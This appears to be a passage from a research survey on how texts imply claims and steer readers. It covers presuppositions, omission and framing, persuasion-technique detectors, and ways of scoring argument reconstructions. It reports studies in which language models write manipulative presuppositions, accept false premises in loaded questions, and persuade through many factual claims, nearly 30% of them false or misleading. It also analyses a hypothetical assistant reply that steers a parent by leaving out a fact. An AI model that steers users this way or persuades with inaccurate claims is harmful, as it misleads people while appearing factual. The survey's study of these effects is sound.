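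Deniability also affects how people judge deception. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, Saul (2021), a philosopher of language, defines a lie as a statement the speaker knows is false and makes in order to deceive. A deliberately misleading statement is true, but the speaker uses it to give the audience a false belief. Saul gives "I'm an expert on statistics" as an example of a lie and "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel" as an example of misleading.

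Many people think misleading someone is less wrong than lying to them. In a standard test case, a dying woman asks a doctor how her son is. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he has since died. "He's fine" would be a lie, whereas "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be true but misleading. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading is no better than lying, except in certain very special contexts. Webber (2023) holds that lying is generally worse, but also describes an argument by Clea Rees that misleading is worse, because a liar exploits only the hearer's trust in what people assert, while a misleader also exploits trust in what they imply. If Saul or Rees is right, a fact-check that passes the doctor's true sentence misses a wrong at least as serious as a lie.

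### Whether leaving a claim unstated helps it persuade

Premise 1 of the argument for the aid was that readers often miss, or do not examine, what a text implies. The study of Italian campaign slogans supports it, because voters resisted the implied claims only when they saw them stated outright. But some voters who left an implied claim unchallenged may have missed it or dismissed it rather than believed it. Reboul's explanation, that people trust a message more when they have put it together themselves, applies only to those who understood what was implied.

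Pastor and Oostdijk also describe a 2022 study in which Fabrizio Macagno analysed six months of tweets by Matteo Salvini, Donald Trump, Jair Bolsonaro and Joe Biden. Macagno found that the leaders systematically presupposed contested claims, as if everyone already accepted them. The study is good evidence of how politicians write, but it doesn't measure what readers came to believe. Macagno also concluded that only people who already shared the leader's outlook could understand the resulting consensus. If so, the tweets may have done more to unite existing supporters than to persuade other people.

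One common theory is that readers process presuppositions superficially. Masia et al. (2023), in *Recalling presupposed information*, explain that readers take presupposed information as background, so they pay it little attention and analyze it little. Three experiments with German readers tested the effect on persuasion more directly. Participants read pairs of sentences and rated how persuasive the message was on seven-point scales. The experiments varied whether the second sentence contained a presupposition trigger and whether the first prepared readers for the presupposed content.

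| Material | Participants | Trigger | Effect when the content was new | Effect after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green advertisements | 124 | "too" | +0.23 points | no reliable difference |
| Advertisements for health products | 83 | "again" | +0.33 points | −0.26 points |
| Political statements on equal opportunities | 76 | factive verbs, such as "know" | +0.59 points | no reliable difference |

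New presuppositions thus had a modest advantage, which fits premise 1. The reading times fit the theory of superficial processing less well, because readers in the political experiment spent about 3.8 seconds on a sentence with a factive verb when its presupposition was new and 2.6 seconds when it was not. They may have used the extra time to incorporate the new information without asking whether it was true. The experiments can't settle this, because participants rated how persuasive a message seemed and nobody measured whether their opinions changed.

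Achimova (2025) found that presuppositions were not generally more credible than plain assertions. When the context hadn't already established the presupposed information, presuppositions triggered by factive verbs were as credible as assertions, but those triggered by words like "stop" and "again" were less credible. How well a presupposition works seems to depend a good deal on its trigger.

The strongest evidence against the idea that being implicit makes a message more persuasive concerns unstated conclusions. In *Standpoint explicitness and persuasive effect*, O'Keefe explains why persuaders might leave their conclusions unstated. A stated conclusion gives critics one more claim to attack. It can also insult an audience by spelling out the obvious, or provoke people who dislike being told what to do. And it takes away the audience's chance to complete the reasoning themselves, and Reboul's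 explanation depends on their doing so.

O'Keefe then pooled 17 studies that compared messages with and without an explicit conclusion, such as AIDS announcements that did or didn't recommend using condoms. *Persuasive Success and Normatively Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) reports that the messages that stated the conclusion were more persuasive, with a correlation of about .10. This is a small effect. If the two groups were equal in size and half of all readers were persuaded, it would mean about 55 in every 100 were persuaded with the conclusion and 45 in every 100 without it. O'Keefe found no evidence for the suggestion in earlier textbooks that leaving out the conclusion works better with clever or sympathetic audiences. Cruz (1991) also found a slight advantage for explicit conclusions in a separate meta-analysis, reported in *Factors Affecting the Suasory Force of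 Implicit and Explicit Conclusions*.

Advertisements seem to be an exception. According to *Variations of Standpoint Explicitness in Advertising* (2010), stating the conclusion made no difference in advertisements, presumably because everyone knows they are meant to sell the product. An average advantage of .10 also doesn't guarantee an advantage in any particular case. Effects of this size are typical of choices in message design, and the same choice can help one message and harm another.

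O'Keefe's result is a problem for the proposed aid, because stating a text's conclusion could make the text more persuasive. One plausible explanation is that some readers never work out an unstated conclusion and so can't be persuaded of it. A note that supplies the conclusion would then help the author persuade them. A parent who had read the school reply as three loose facts would learn from the note that they form a case for Northfield, and might find it convincing. The effect may be different when a separate reader's aid states the conclusion, especially if the note also includes what the parent would have to accept. O'Keefe's studies don't test that, because in them the persuader stated the conclusion.

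The meta-analysis and the slogan study can both be right, because O'Keefe's messages supported a conclusion and left out only the conclusion, whereas the slogans hid the doubtful claims. A shrewd persuader would therefore state the conclusion and hide the weakest premise. This suggests that an aid should prioritise unstated premises and presuppositions. Telling a parent "This reply favours Northfield" may mostly make the reply more persuasive, while "You have Eastgate's staffing record here but not Northfield's" gives the parent something to check.

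### Presuppositions that language models write and accept

AI systems also use presuppositions when they write persuasively. Garassino and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 to continue speeches in the persona of Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni and Nicola Zingaretti. They compared two generated texts for each politician with two real speeches from election rallies. On average, the generated texts contained more questionable presuppositions, many of them in slogans built on verbs of change, such as "we must build our future".

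The prompts told ChatGPT to be persuasive and gave it a few lines of a real speech to continue, so an assistant answering a parent's question might presuppose much less. Accepting what "we must build our future" presupposes also probably does a reader little harm, so the number of presuppositions in a text is a poor measure of how much it could mislead someone.

*ChatGPT for President!: Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) repeated the comparison with ChatGPT-4 and again found many potentially manipulative presuppositions. The model tended to use verbs of change in stock phrases, while politicians relied more on descriptions like "the Euromonster" and used presupposition triggers in more varied ways. Garassino and colleagues warn that readers would struggle to notice these differences unaided. Both versions of ChatGPT are now old,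 and current systems may write differently.

Models can also fail to object when a user presupposes something false. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested this using the positions German parties declared on 38 political claims before the 2024 European elections. They asked GPT-4o and two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, direct questions about what a party supported. They also asked 882 loaded questions that assumed a false answer, and collected three responses to each from every model. Using both kinds of question let them distinguish a model that didn't know a party's position from one that knew it but didn't correct the mistake.

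Lachenmaier and colleagues found that, overall, the models they tested had significant difficulty rejecting false beliefs. One loaded question was whether voters resented the far-right AfD for not favouring permanent border controls, which the party does favour. Llama answered that there were signs that many voters were angry about it. GPT-4o did better when asked whether voters had discovered that the CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency, replying that the parties had supported no such plan.

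A model that fails at answering a loaded question may still be able to list what the question takes for granted, since the tasks are different. But an aid also has to detect presuppositions that nobody has pointed out. If it accepts the AfD claim as readily as Llama did, it will leave the claim out of its note, and a reader who doesn't know the party's position will have no reason to question it.

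## Steering by wording, selection and framing

An aid could list every implied claim in the school reply and still miss much of what steers the parent towards Northfield. The reply gives only one school's staffing record, and a list of implied claims need not mention that. The aid's second job is to point out such steering, which requires a definition of steering that people can apply to a particular sentence.

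### A test for steering

Take some feature of a text, such as a loaded word or a missing fact. The feature steers readers towards a conclusion if two conditions hold:

1. Readers are more likely to accept the conclusion than they would be after reading a plainer version without the feature.
2. The difference does not come from a reason that the feature gives them.

A reason here is a claim that would support the conclusion if it were true. The plainer version depends on the feature. For wording, it makes the same claims in more neutral words. For order, it rearranges the same sentences. For selection, it restores a relevant fact that the text left out. For framing, which is the choice of angle, it presents the same matter from another angle. An omission can't give a reason, so it always meets the second condition. Whether it steers depends on whether the missing fact would have changed readers'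 minds.

The first condition is about readers, so only an experiment can settle it. An aid that reads just the text has to predict the result, which is hard. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on pairs of replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. One reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind. Models that scored each reply separately picked the successful one 54 to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions improved when the models worked through six persuasion strategies one at a time.

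Steering differs from lying because it can consist entirely of true sentences. If the assistant had invented the claim that Northfield has had only one head teacher, it would have given the parent a reason, but a false one that a fact-check could catch. Steering also differs from manipulation because it can work in full view, as when a charity's leaflet steers readers who know why it shows a hungry child. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) adopts a definition of persuasion as intentional, non-coercive influence through symbols, usually language. Steering need not be intentional, so an aid can report it in a machine-written text without anyone having to establish intent.

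### Hard cases

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant how to get to Paris, and it replies that the train takes two and a half hours and the flight takes four, including check-in. Both times are correct, but the assistant doesn't mention that the train costs three times as much. The times give the traveller a reason to take the train, but leaving out the price steers them towards it. If they had asked only which was faster, the price would have been irrelevant and the same answer would not have steered them. Whether a selection of facts steers the reader therefore depends on their question as well as the text.

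A vivid true story is harder to classify. A columnist who opposes closing a hospital might open with a man who died in an ambulance on the long drive to the next one. His death is some evidence that the closure could lead to more deaths, so the story gives readers a reason to oppose it. One could test whether the story also steers them by comparing it with a single plain sentence that reports the death, the distance and the driving time. If readers find the story more convincing than the sentence, the difference is steering. This test doesn't require anyone to decide how much one death ought to count.

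An honest expert's confident tone is the hardest case to classify. "That mole is harmless" differs from "I think that mole is probably harmless" because it implies that the doctor is sure. If the doctor is usually right when sure, the tone is a reason to believe the diagnosis. But if a speaker sounds equally sure about everything, the tone carries no information, and any persuasion it adds is steering. Since readers can't tell from a single reply which kind of speaker wrote it, an aid with no evidence of the speaker's track record should probably leave confident tone unmarked.

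### The steering in the school reply

The reply makes four choices that an aid could point out:

| Choice | What the reply does | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Gives the number of head teachers at Eastgate only | Adds the number at Northfield over the same five years |
| Wording | "three head teachers in five years" | "two changes of head teacher in five years" |
| Framing | Compares the schools on popularity and stability | Also mentions results, class sizes or the walk to school |
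| Order | Puts the parent's wish for stability straight after Eastgate's record | Puts the wish first |

The framing would not be steering if the parent had said that only stability mattered. The wording matters little, although "three" sounds worse than "two" for the same events. The missing number matters much more, because if Northfield has had four head teachers, the parent's wish for stability becomes a reason to choose Eastgate. No change of wording or order could have that effect.

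The opening sentence, about what most parents choose, is not in the table. It gives a reason, though a weak one, and putting it first probably makes little difference in such a short reply.

### Lists, spans and classifiers

Most research on detection starts from a list of persuasion techniques. Annotators look for each technique and mark its *span*, which may be one word or several sentences. Developers then train a classifier on the marked texts or prompt a language model with the list. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, used 25 techniques in six groups:

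| Group | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | name calling, guilt by association, casting doubt, appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation |
| Justification | appeals to patriotism, authority, popularity, fear and values |
| Distraction | straw man, whataboutism, red herring, appeal to pity |
| Simplification | causal oversimplification, false dilemma, consequential oversimplification, false equivalence |
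| Call | slogans, conversation killers, appeal to time |
| Manipulative wording | loaded language, vagueness, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition |

Only some of the techniques on this list, such as loaded language and repetition, are steering in the sense defined above. Appeals to authority and popularity don't count because they give reasons, and a false dilemma doesn't count because it rests on a premise that a reader can dispute. An annotator using this list would probably label the first sentence of the school reply an appeal to popularity and leave the other two sentences unmarked. None of the 25 techniques covers leaving out a fact.

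The list grew out of a series of competitions. In 2019 Giovanni Da San Martino and colleagues published a collection of English news articles in which annotators had marked 18 propaganda techniques. SemEval, a recurring set of contests in which research teams test systems on shared language data, included a contest on detecting these techniques in 2020. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) describes its two subtasks. In span identification, systems had to find the stretches of text that used a technique, and in technique classification they had to name the technique in a given stretch. The organisers merged the 18 techniques into 14. Later contests covered memes in 2021 and 2024, and news in nine languages in 2023, when the list had 23 techniques.

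Researchers usually report results as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a system's marks that are right) with recall (the share of the annotators' marks that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In *ProBel*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) tested systems on English and Arabic news, with some Arabic social media posts. In one test, systems only had to say whether an English sentence contained any of 23 rhetorical techniques. GPT-5 scored 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.67, where a perfect score is 1 and random guessing scored 0.47. A much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.74. This fits an older pattern, reported in *When Agents Persuade* (2026), of prompted language models doing significantly worse than classifiers trained for the job.

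Scores fall sharply when a system also has to locate and name the technique. The best fine-tuned model in *ProBel* scored 0.26 on English spans and 0.42 on Arabic ones. If a system and the annotators mark the same amount of text, 0.26 means only about a quarter of the system's marks match theirs. An existing browser assistant that highlights sentences by technique also scores low. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) reports that its classifier averages an F1 of 0.42 across nine languages when every decision counts equally, and 0.24 when every technique counts equally. The second figure is lower because systems do badly on rare techniques.

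Stronger models may improve on these scores, but part of the difficulty lies in the task. Kmainasi and colleagues compared the English spans marked by individual annotators with the final annotations and found agreement of 0.535, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Piskorski and colleagues found that whataboutism, red herrings, straw men and false equivalence were among the hardest techniques for annotators, because recognising them means remembering what someone said earlier or knowing the subject. Vagueness was hard because it requires "noticing the absence of clarity". Loaded language was the most common label in their corpus, with 1,110 cases compared with 74 for false equivalence, so a detector can reach a respectable average score by finding emotive words.

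### Persuasion written by AI systems

Annotators built these collections mostly from human writing. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Persuaficial benchmark to test whether AI-written persuasion is harder to spot than human-written persuasion. The source material was human texts that annotators had labelled persuasive, taken from news articles, diplomats' social media posts and Change My View. Four language models then produced four new versions of each text, giving about 65,000 texts in six languages. In the "open-ended" version, a model saw only a short factual summary and wrote freely from it.

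The same four models then classified each text as persuasive or not, without being shown any examples. The table gives the average change for English texts across all detectors and sources, and the scores of one detector, GPT-4.1 Mini, on the news texts.

| Version | Average change in F1 from human texts | GPT-4.1 Mini on news |
|---|---|---|
| Human original | – | 0.74 |
| Paraphrase | −0.7% | 0.70 |
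| Rewritten to persuade more subtly | −20.4% | 0.40 |
| Rewritten to persuade more strongly | +5.3% | 0.81 |
| Open-ended | +9.8% | 0.90 |

The pattern held in all six languages. By default, the models wrote persuasion that was easy to spot and full of imperatives. When told to be subtle, they used "might" more often and tended to use plain statements instead of exclamations and rhetorical questions. The school reply resembles these subtle versions because it consists of three plain statements with no emotive words.

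A drop in detection might also mean that the subtle versions were no longer persuasive. Modzelewski and colleagues had two annotators check 400 of the English texts, and almost 98% met the criteria for persuasion. But the annotators judged how the texts read, and nobody measured whether the texts changed readers' opinions. The four detectors' F1 scores on human texts from Change My View, between 0.62 and 0.67, are also unimpressive. Half the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that called everything persuasive would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. If F1 here measures success on the persuasive texts, as is usual for a yes-or-no task, that detector would score 0.67.

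A larger problem for the proposed aid is that text can persuade by giving good reasons as well as by steering. An excellent argument on Change My View counts as persuasive, so a detector that flags it has done this task correctly.

### Scoring rhetoric and flagging fallacies

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, describe a tool that comes closer to a non-verdict aid. It scores the rhetorical cues in a text and makes no judgment about whether the claims are true or the reasoning valid. Its 15 dimensions follow Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

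- Reason: evidence, specificity, logic and cohesion, argumentation, and the opponent's view.
- Character: authority and credibility, politeness, commitment, and style.
- Emotion: sentiment, impact, engagement, reciprocity, scarcity and urgency, and propaganda.

The tool measures these through 55 smaller features, mostly by matching words against lists. If a text has *r* matches for a feature in every 100 tokens, the score for that feature is usually

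*s* = 1 − e^(−0.5*r*)

Two matches per 100 tokens give a feature a score of about 0.63, and further matches add less and less. A dimension's score is the average of its features' scores. Readers can trace a score back to the words that produced it. But the formula suits long texts better than short ones. The school reply has only 24 words, so a single match would give a feature a score of about 0.88.

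Gong and colleagues checked the scores by showing people pairs of texts, one scoring high on a dimension and one low, and asking which showed more of that quality. People's choices matched the tool's scores in 86.2% of 289 comparisons. Gong and colleagues also used the 55 features to predict which arguments people found convincing in four existing datasets. The tool did better than GPT-4o on two of them and worse on the other two, with F1 scores from 0.43 to 0.77. Signs of engagement, such as personal pronouns and direct address, were associated with less persuasive arguments in all four datasets.

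The index shows that software can describe rhetoric without grading it, although the name of its "propaganda" dimension implies a judgment. It doesn't separate steering from reasons, since a statistic raises the evidence score and an emotive word raises the sentiment score. It also lowers a speaker's authority score for hedging, so the doctor who says "probably" scores lower whether or not the mole is harmless. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it captures implicit framing and irony poorly, and both matter a good deal to the proposed aid.

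*Skeptik* (Fan Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that instead names faults in news articles. The extension sends an article's text to a language model with definitions and examples of nine fallacies: evading the burden of proof, straw man, red herring, cherry picking, false analogy, hasty generalisation, post hoc reasoning, false cause and vagueness. The model returns the numbers of the suspect sentences, and the extension underlines those sentences in colours that stand for groups of fallacies. Readers can open a brief explanation, then a correction with evidence, then a warning about similar tricks, or they can chat with the model. Lei, who led the project, said in Arizona State University's report on the tool that the goal "isn't to tell people what to think", and the notes use phrases such as "This may be an example of". A later section considers whether a fallacy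 label can avoid being a verdict.

Fan and colleagues evaluated Skeptik in three ways:

- They ran it on 3,825 articles that analysts at Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates news sources, had scored for reliability and bias. More reliable articles had fewer flags per 1,000 words (a correlation of −0.30), and more biased ones had more (0.27).
- Fifty crowdworkers tried it on case studies and rated its detection 4.14 out of 5 on average.
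- Five experts used it for about half an hour each. One said that it had caught things they would have missed. Another found some of its notes vague.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that the flagged sentences contain the fallacies, since they had no dataset that recorded which sentences were fallacious. A tool that only recognised angry opinion pieces might produce similar correlations, and crowdworkers who like a tool may not notice its mistakes. One of the paper's examples looks doubtful. A sentence in *The Economist* said that extreme cold could worsen low attendance at Iowa's party caucuses and that forecasters expected a blizzard. Skeptik flagged this as a hasty generalisation, but the sentence describes a risk and doesn't generalise from anything.

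### Omissions

Skeptik has a category for selective evidence, called cherry picking. Fan and colleagues list it among five fallacies that a model can't reliably identify from the article alone, since finding what an author left out requires checking other sources. They leave automatic retrieval of outside information to future work.

Span-based detectors face a more basic obstacle because an omission has no words to mark. In *ProBel*, annotators recorded each technique by marking the words that expressed it, which can't be done for Northfield's missing staffing record. An annotator could label the sentence about Eastgate instead, but that sentence is accurate and would be harmless in a reply that covered both schools. A model trained on such data never sees an omission labeled as one, so a high score on the test set would not show whether it could detect omissions.

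An aid could still find some omissions using only the conversation. The parent asked about two schools, so a fact about one raises the same question about the other. The aid could make a table with a column for each school and a row for each kind of fact in the reply. The row for head teachers would have "three" under Eastgate and a blank under Northfield, and the aid could report the blank without knowing what belongs there. None of the detectors described above works this way.

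The grid covers only subjects that the reply raises. If the council plans to close Northfield next summer and the reply doesn't mention it, the grid will have no row for the closure. To find out about it, the aid would have to search for information about both schools, as in the second step of Forethought's design. It would then have to choose which of the omitted facts to mention, from the closure to the colour of the uniform, and that choice could also steer the parent.

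### Persuasion through factual claims

The largest study of the question suggests that persuasive AI systems do not rely on emotive language, although most technique lists give it a great deal of space. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade each person of a position on one of 707 political issues in up to ten turns. People rated their agreement before and after on a scale of 0 to 100, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

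The experiments randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing did worse than the bare instruction. Tailoring messages to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Persuasion rose with *information density*, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and information density explained 44% of the variation in effect between the conditions.

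Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the instructions but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations may have helped. Later experiments make it more plausible that the claims themselves mattered. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters. When the researchers made an AI system write at human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The restriction also changed length and speed, but in a separate analysis claims were more closely associated with persuasion than words were. The AI systems also used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, so a detector that looked for forceful language would have flagged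 the humans more often, even though they were less persuasive.

AI systems also argue mainly from information when nobody has asked them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models, using questions from Reddit, and had one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the persuasion techniques in the replies. All but 3 of 7,657 replies contained at least one, but the most common technique, in 68.9% of replies, was "logical appeal", which most helpful answers would contain. Framing, which is closer to steering, appeared in 34.3% of AI replies and about 5% of people's comments on the same questions. The AI replies were probably longer, which would explain part of the gap.

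Whether a stream of factual claims counts as steering depends on why it persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) suggest that each claim may add a little support, that more claims may make it likelier that one of them suits the listener, or that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the first two cases, people may simply be responding to reasons, but the third would be steering by volume. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

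An aid could report the volume and selection of claims about a policy without taking a view on the policy itself: "This reply makes 25 factual claims in favour of the policy and none against it." The count doesn't show that the reply is unfair, because a reply about the dangers of smoking might look equally one-sided.

The accuracy of the claims is a more serious gap. In the 2025 study, the conditions that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (nearly 30%) were false or misleading. Listeners in the 2026 experiments were largely unable to tell when claims were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much listeners felt their partner had lied or made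 things up. A note that withholds verdicts can show readers that all 22 claims point the same way, but they would also need a fact-check to learn which ones were wrong.

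## What a faithful reconstruction is and how to measure it

The case for an aid that gives no verdicts depends on a language model being able to state faithfully what a text implies. To test whether a model can do this, a researcher first has to decide whether the statement should match what the author meant, what the words support, or what readers take away, since these may differ.

### The author, the text and the readers

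Suppose a columnist who supports speed cameras writes, "Since the council put cameras on Mill Road, police have recorded twice as many speeding offences there." The columnist means that the cameras are catching drivers who used to get away with speeding. Some readers conclude that driving on Mill Road has got worse, and others that the council wants the money from fines. The sentence supports only the weaker claim that the cameras probably had something to do with the rise. An aid's report could be faithful to what the columnist meant, to what some readers concluded, or to what the sentence supports.

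Each case needs different evidence. A researcher can find out what the columnist meant by asking, or by reading earlier columns. An analyst works out what the sentence supports by using logic and the kind of reasoning about helpful speakers that Grice described. A researcher who wants to know what readers take from the sentence has to study a sample of them.

Implied conclusions depend by definition on the reader, so reader uptake is the natural target for them. For premises, what the text supports is a better target, because a parent can decide on Northfield without noticing a premise about its staffing record. The author's meaning matters most when a note attributes a claim to someone. For example, "The columnist implies that the council wants the money" would be false, but "Some readers will take this to mean that the council wants the money" would be true.

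With the school reply, it isn't clear that the author meant anything. The nearest substitute for an intention is the instructions the assistant received. If the company behind the assistant had told it to recommend Northfield, that would be good evidence of what the reply was for.

### Accuracy, completeness and parsimony

Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, call a reconstruction faithful if it preserves the argument's intent without introducing or distorting information. They split faithfulness into three criteria because asking a single overall question missed too many faults.

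| Criterion | What it requires | A failure in the school example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The premises and conclusion match the original, with no misinterpretation | "A school that changes its head teacher can't give a child a stable start." The reply mentions three head teachers in five years, not a single change. |
| Completeness | The reconstruction includes every premise essential to the argument | "Eastgate has had three head teachers and you want a stable start, so choose Northfield." This omits the premise that Northfield has had fewer. |
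| Parsimony | The reconstruction includes no premise that the conclusion can do without | "Children get upset when a head teacher leaves." The parent already wants stability, so the argument needs no reason for wanting it. |

Parsimony here is about what goes into the reconstruction, whereas Paglieri and Woods used the word for the hearer's saving of effort.

Ryu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check the output of AAR, an earlier system that reconstructs arguments automatically. GPT-5.2 found misrepresented premises in 44.2% of the reconstructions, unnecessary premises in 48.3% and missing ones in 20.0%. Missing premises were the least common fault, but they may be the worst one in a reader's aid. A parent can ignore a strange or unnecessary premise, but nothing in the reconstruction would show them that the premise about Northfield was missing.

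Completeness should be scored somewhat differently for an aid that gives no verdicts. A grader should count a note as complete if it points out that Northfield's staffing record is missing. Otherwise, the aid would score better by inventing one.

The three criteria also don't determine which target to use. A grader who has only the Mill Road column would mark "the council wants the money" as inaccurate, even if half the newspaper's readers had drawn that conclusion.

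### Overlap with a reference answer

The simplest way to score a reconstruction is to compare its words with a reference answer. Stahl, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mind the Gap* with essays by learners of English. They deleted an important sentence from each of 17,762 arguments, marked the gap and trained a model to fill it. In an essay about banning smoking in restaurants, the deleted sentence was "Smoking is not healthy to anyone."

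They scored the results with ROUGE, which counts how much of the reference reappears in the model's answer. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The better of their two models scored 21.83 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 and 4.64 on ROUGE-2. They also used BERTScore, which compares *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words in context. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

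Word overlap can score a reconstruction with the opposite meaning above a more accurate one. "Smoking is healthy to anyone" contains five of the six words in the deleted sentence but reverses its meaning. "Cigarettes damage everybody's lungs" is much closer in meaning but contains none of the six. Embeddings are better at matching paraphrases, but a sentence and its negation can still have very similar embeddings because they share a subject and most of their words.

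A low score is also weak evidence that the model was wrong, because people word the same missing premise in many ways. Pastor and Oostdijk report that in a 2016 study by Boltužić and Šnajder, the premises different annotators wrote for the same gaps had a word overlap of only 32%.

When researchers delete a sentence from a learner's argument, they know what is missing. But the learner wrote that sentence, so it may not resemble what writers leave out. Some of the deleted sentences also added little to the argument. Five annotators compared 200 of the arguments before and after deletion. Their combined judgments were that 61% had become less sufficient, meaning that they gave less reason to accept a clear conclusion, while 29% were about as sufficient as before and 10% were more so. A model would therefore lose marks for failing to restore a sentence even when the argument didn't need it.

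### Checking entailment with a solver

A program can check whether the premises of a reconstruction entail its conclusion without needing a reference answer. Ryu and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. A language model translates the premises and conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for words like "all", "some" and "if".
2. A program called a SAT solver determines whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion was false.
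3. If they couldn't, the reconstruction is valid.

The solver's answer is mathematically certain, so mistakes can come only from the translation. A human expert judged 99.0% of 209 translations correct.

This check finds missing steps and also premises that no proof of the conclusion uses. AAR included unused premises in 32.2% of its reconstructions. The solver therefore helps with completeness and parsimony, but it can't detect a premise that misrepresents the text. All of AAR's finished reconstructions were valid, but when a model judge compared them with those of a newer engine, GAAR, it chose AAR's in only 21.4% of cases, excluding ties.

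Requiring validity can make a reconstruction less faithful. AAR turned 80.6% of inductive arguments, whose premises make the conclusion likely but not certain, into deductive ones. Suppose someone argues that Eastgate's next head teacher will probably leave soon because the last few did. A system that has to produce a valid argument might add the premise "Every head teacher at Eastgate leaves soon", and the solver would accept the result.

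Some arguments are invalid, and a faithful reconstruction of one must fail a solver's validity test. In an example from Ryu and colleagues, someone reasons that snow means cold weather, that the weather is cold, and that it must therefore be snowing. A solver would reject an accurate copy of this argument but accept a version that began "If it is cold, then it is snowing", which the speaker never claimed.

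### Expert graders and model judges

An expert can accept any wording that captures the right claim and reject a valid argument that the author never made. But expert annotation is slow. Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators managed about 7.5 tweets an hour and said their work got noticeably worse after two hours in a day.

Grading a reconstruction is easier than writing one, but a grader may accept one too easily. Pastor and Oostdijk also employed two validators, who saw the existing annotations and either picked the soundest or wrote their own. The validators agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with each other. Pastor and Oostdijk don't treat this as evidence that the majority was right, because choosing among existing readings is a different task from finding one. A grader who reads "Northfield has had fewer head teachers" may think it obviously correct and never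 consider that the reply might rest on the neighbours' choices. Asking graders to write their own reconstruction before they see the tool's would reduce this problem but take even more time.

Model judges are much cheaper. The judge that preferred GAAR to AAR agreed with a human expert on 89.2% of 120 sampled pairs. But picking the better of two reconstructions doesn't show that either is good. In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge and also ran both engines. Ryu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, and GAAR still came out ahead. This makes simple favouritism less likely, but different models may still miss the same things. If they all tend to overlook a missing staffing record, a judge will rate an incomplete note as complete.

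### Multiple choice and word cues

A multiple-choice test avoids the problem of wording, because the model only has to pick an answer. The best-known example is *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017). Each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidates for the implicit premise that connects them. One candidate makes the reason support the claim, and the other makes it support the opposite claim.

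The questions came from readers' comments on *New York Times* debates. One commenter argued that it should be illegal to declaw cats because they need their claws "for defense and instinct". Crowdworkers first wrote a premise that would turn this reason against the claim, such as "most house cats don't face enemies". They then changed it as little as possible so that it supported the original claim, giving "most house cats face enemies". After several rounds of checking, Habernal and colleagues had 1,970 questions.

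A group of 173 people answered 100 of the questions, ten each, and scored 79.8% on average. People with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%, while general education and familiarity with the topic made little difference. The best model tested scored 56%, when guessing would score 50%.

About two years later, the language model BERT reached 77% in its best run, less than three points below the human average. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, suspected that this was too good, because the test requires knowledge of the world that nobody had given BERT. They found that the correct option contained the word "not" more often than the wrong one. In 64% of the questions, only one option contained "not", and choosing that option was right 61% of the time. Someone who followed this rule and guessed the rest would score about 57%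 across the whole dataset without understanding the arguments. On the final test questions, the rule was right only 52% of the time, but "not" was one of many such cues.

Niven and Kao then trained and tested BERT on the two options without the claim or the reason, and it still reached 71%. Adding only the reasons raised its best score by four points, and adding only the claims raised it by two. Together, these gains account for the six-point difference between 71% and BERT's best score with the full input. Niven and Kao concluded that cues explained all of BERT's success.

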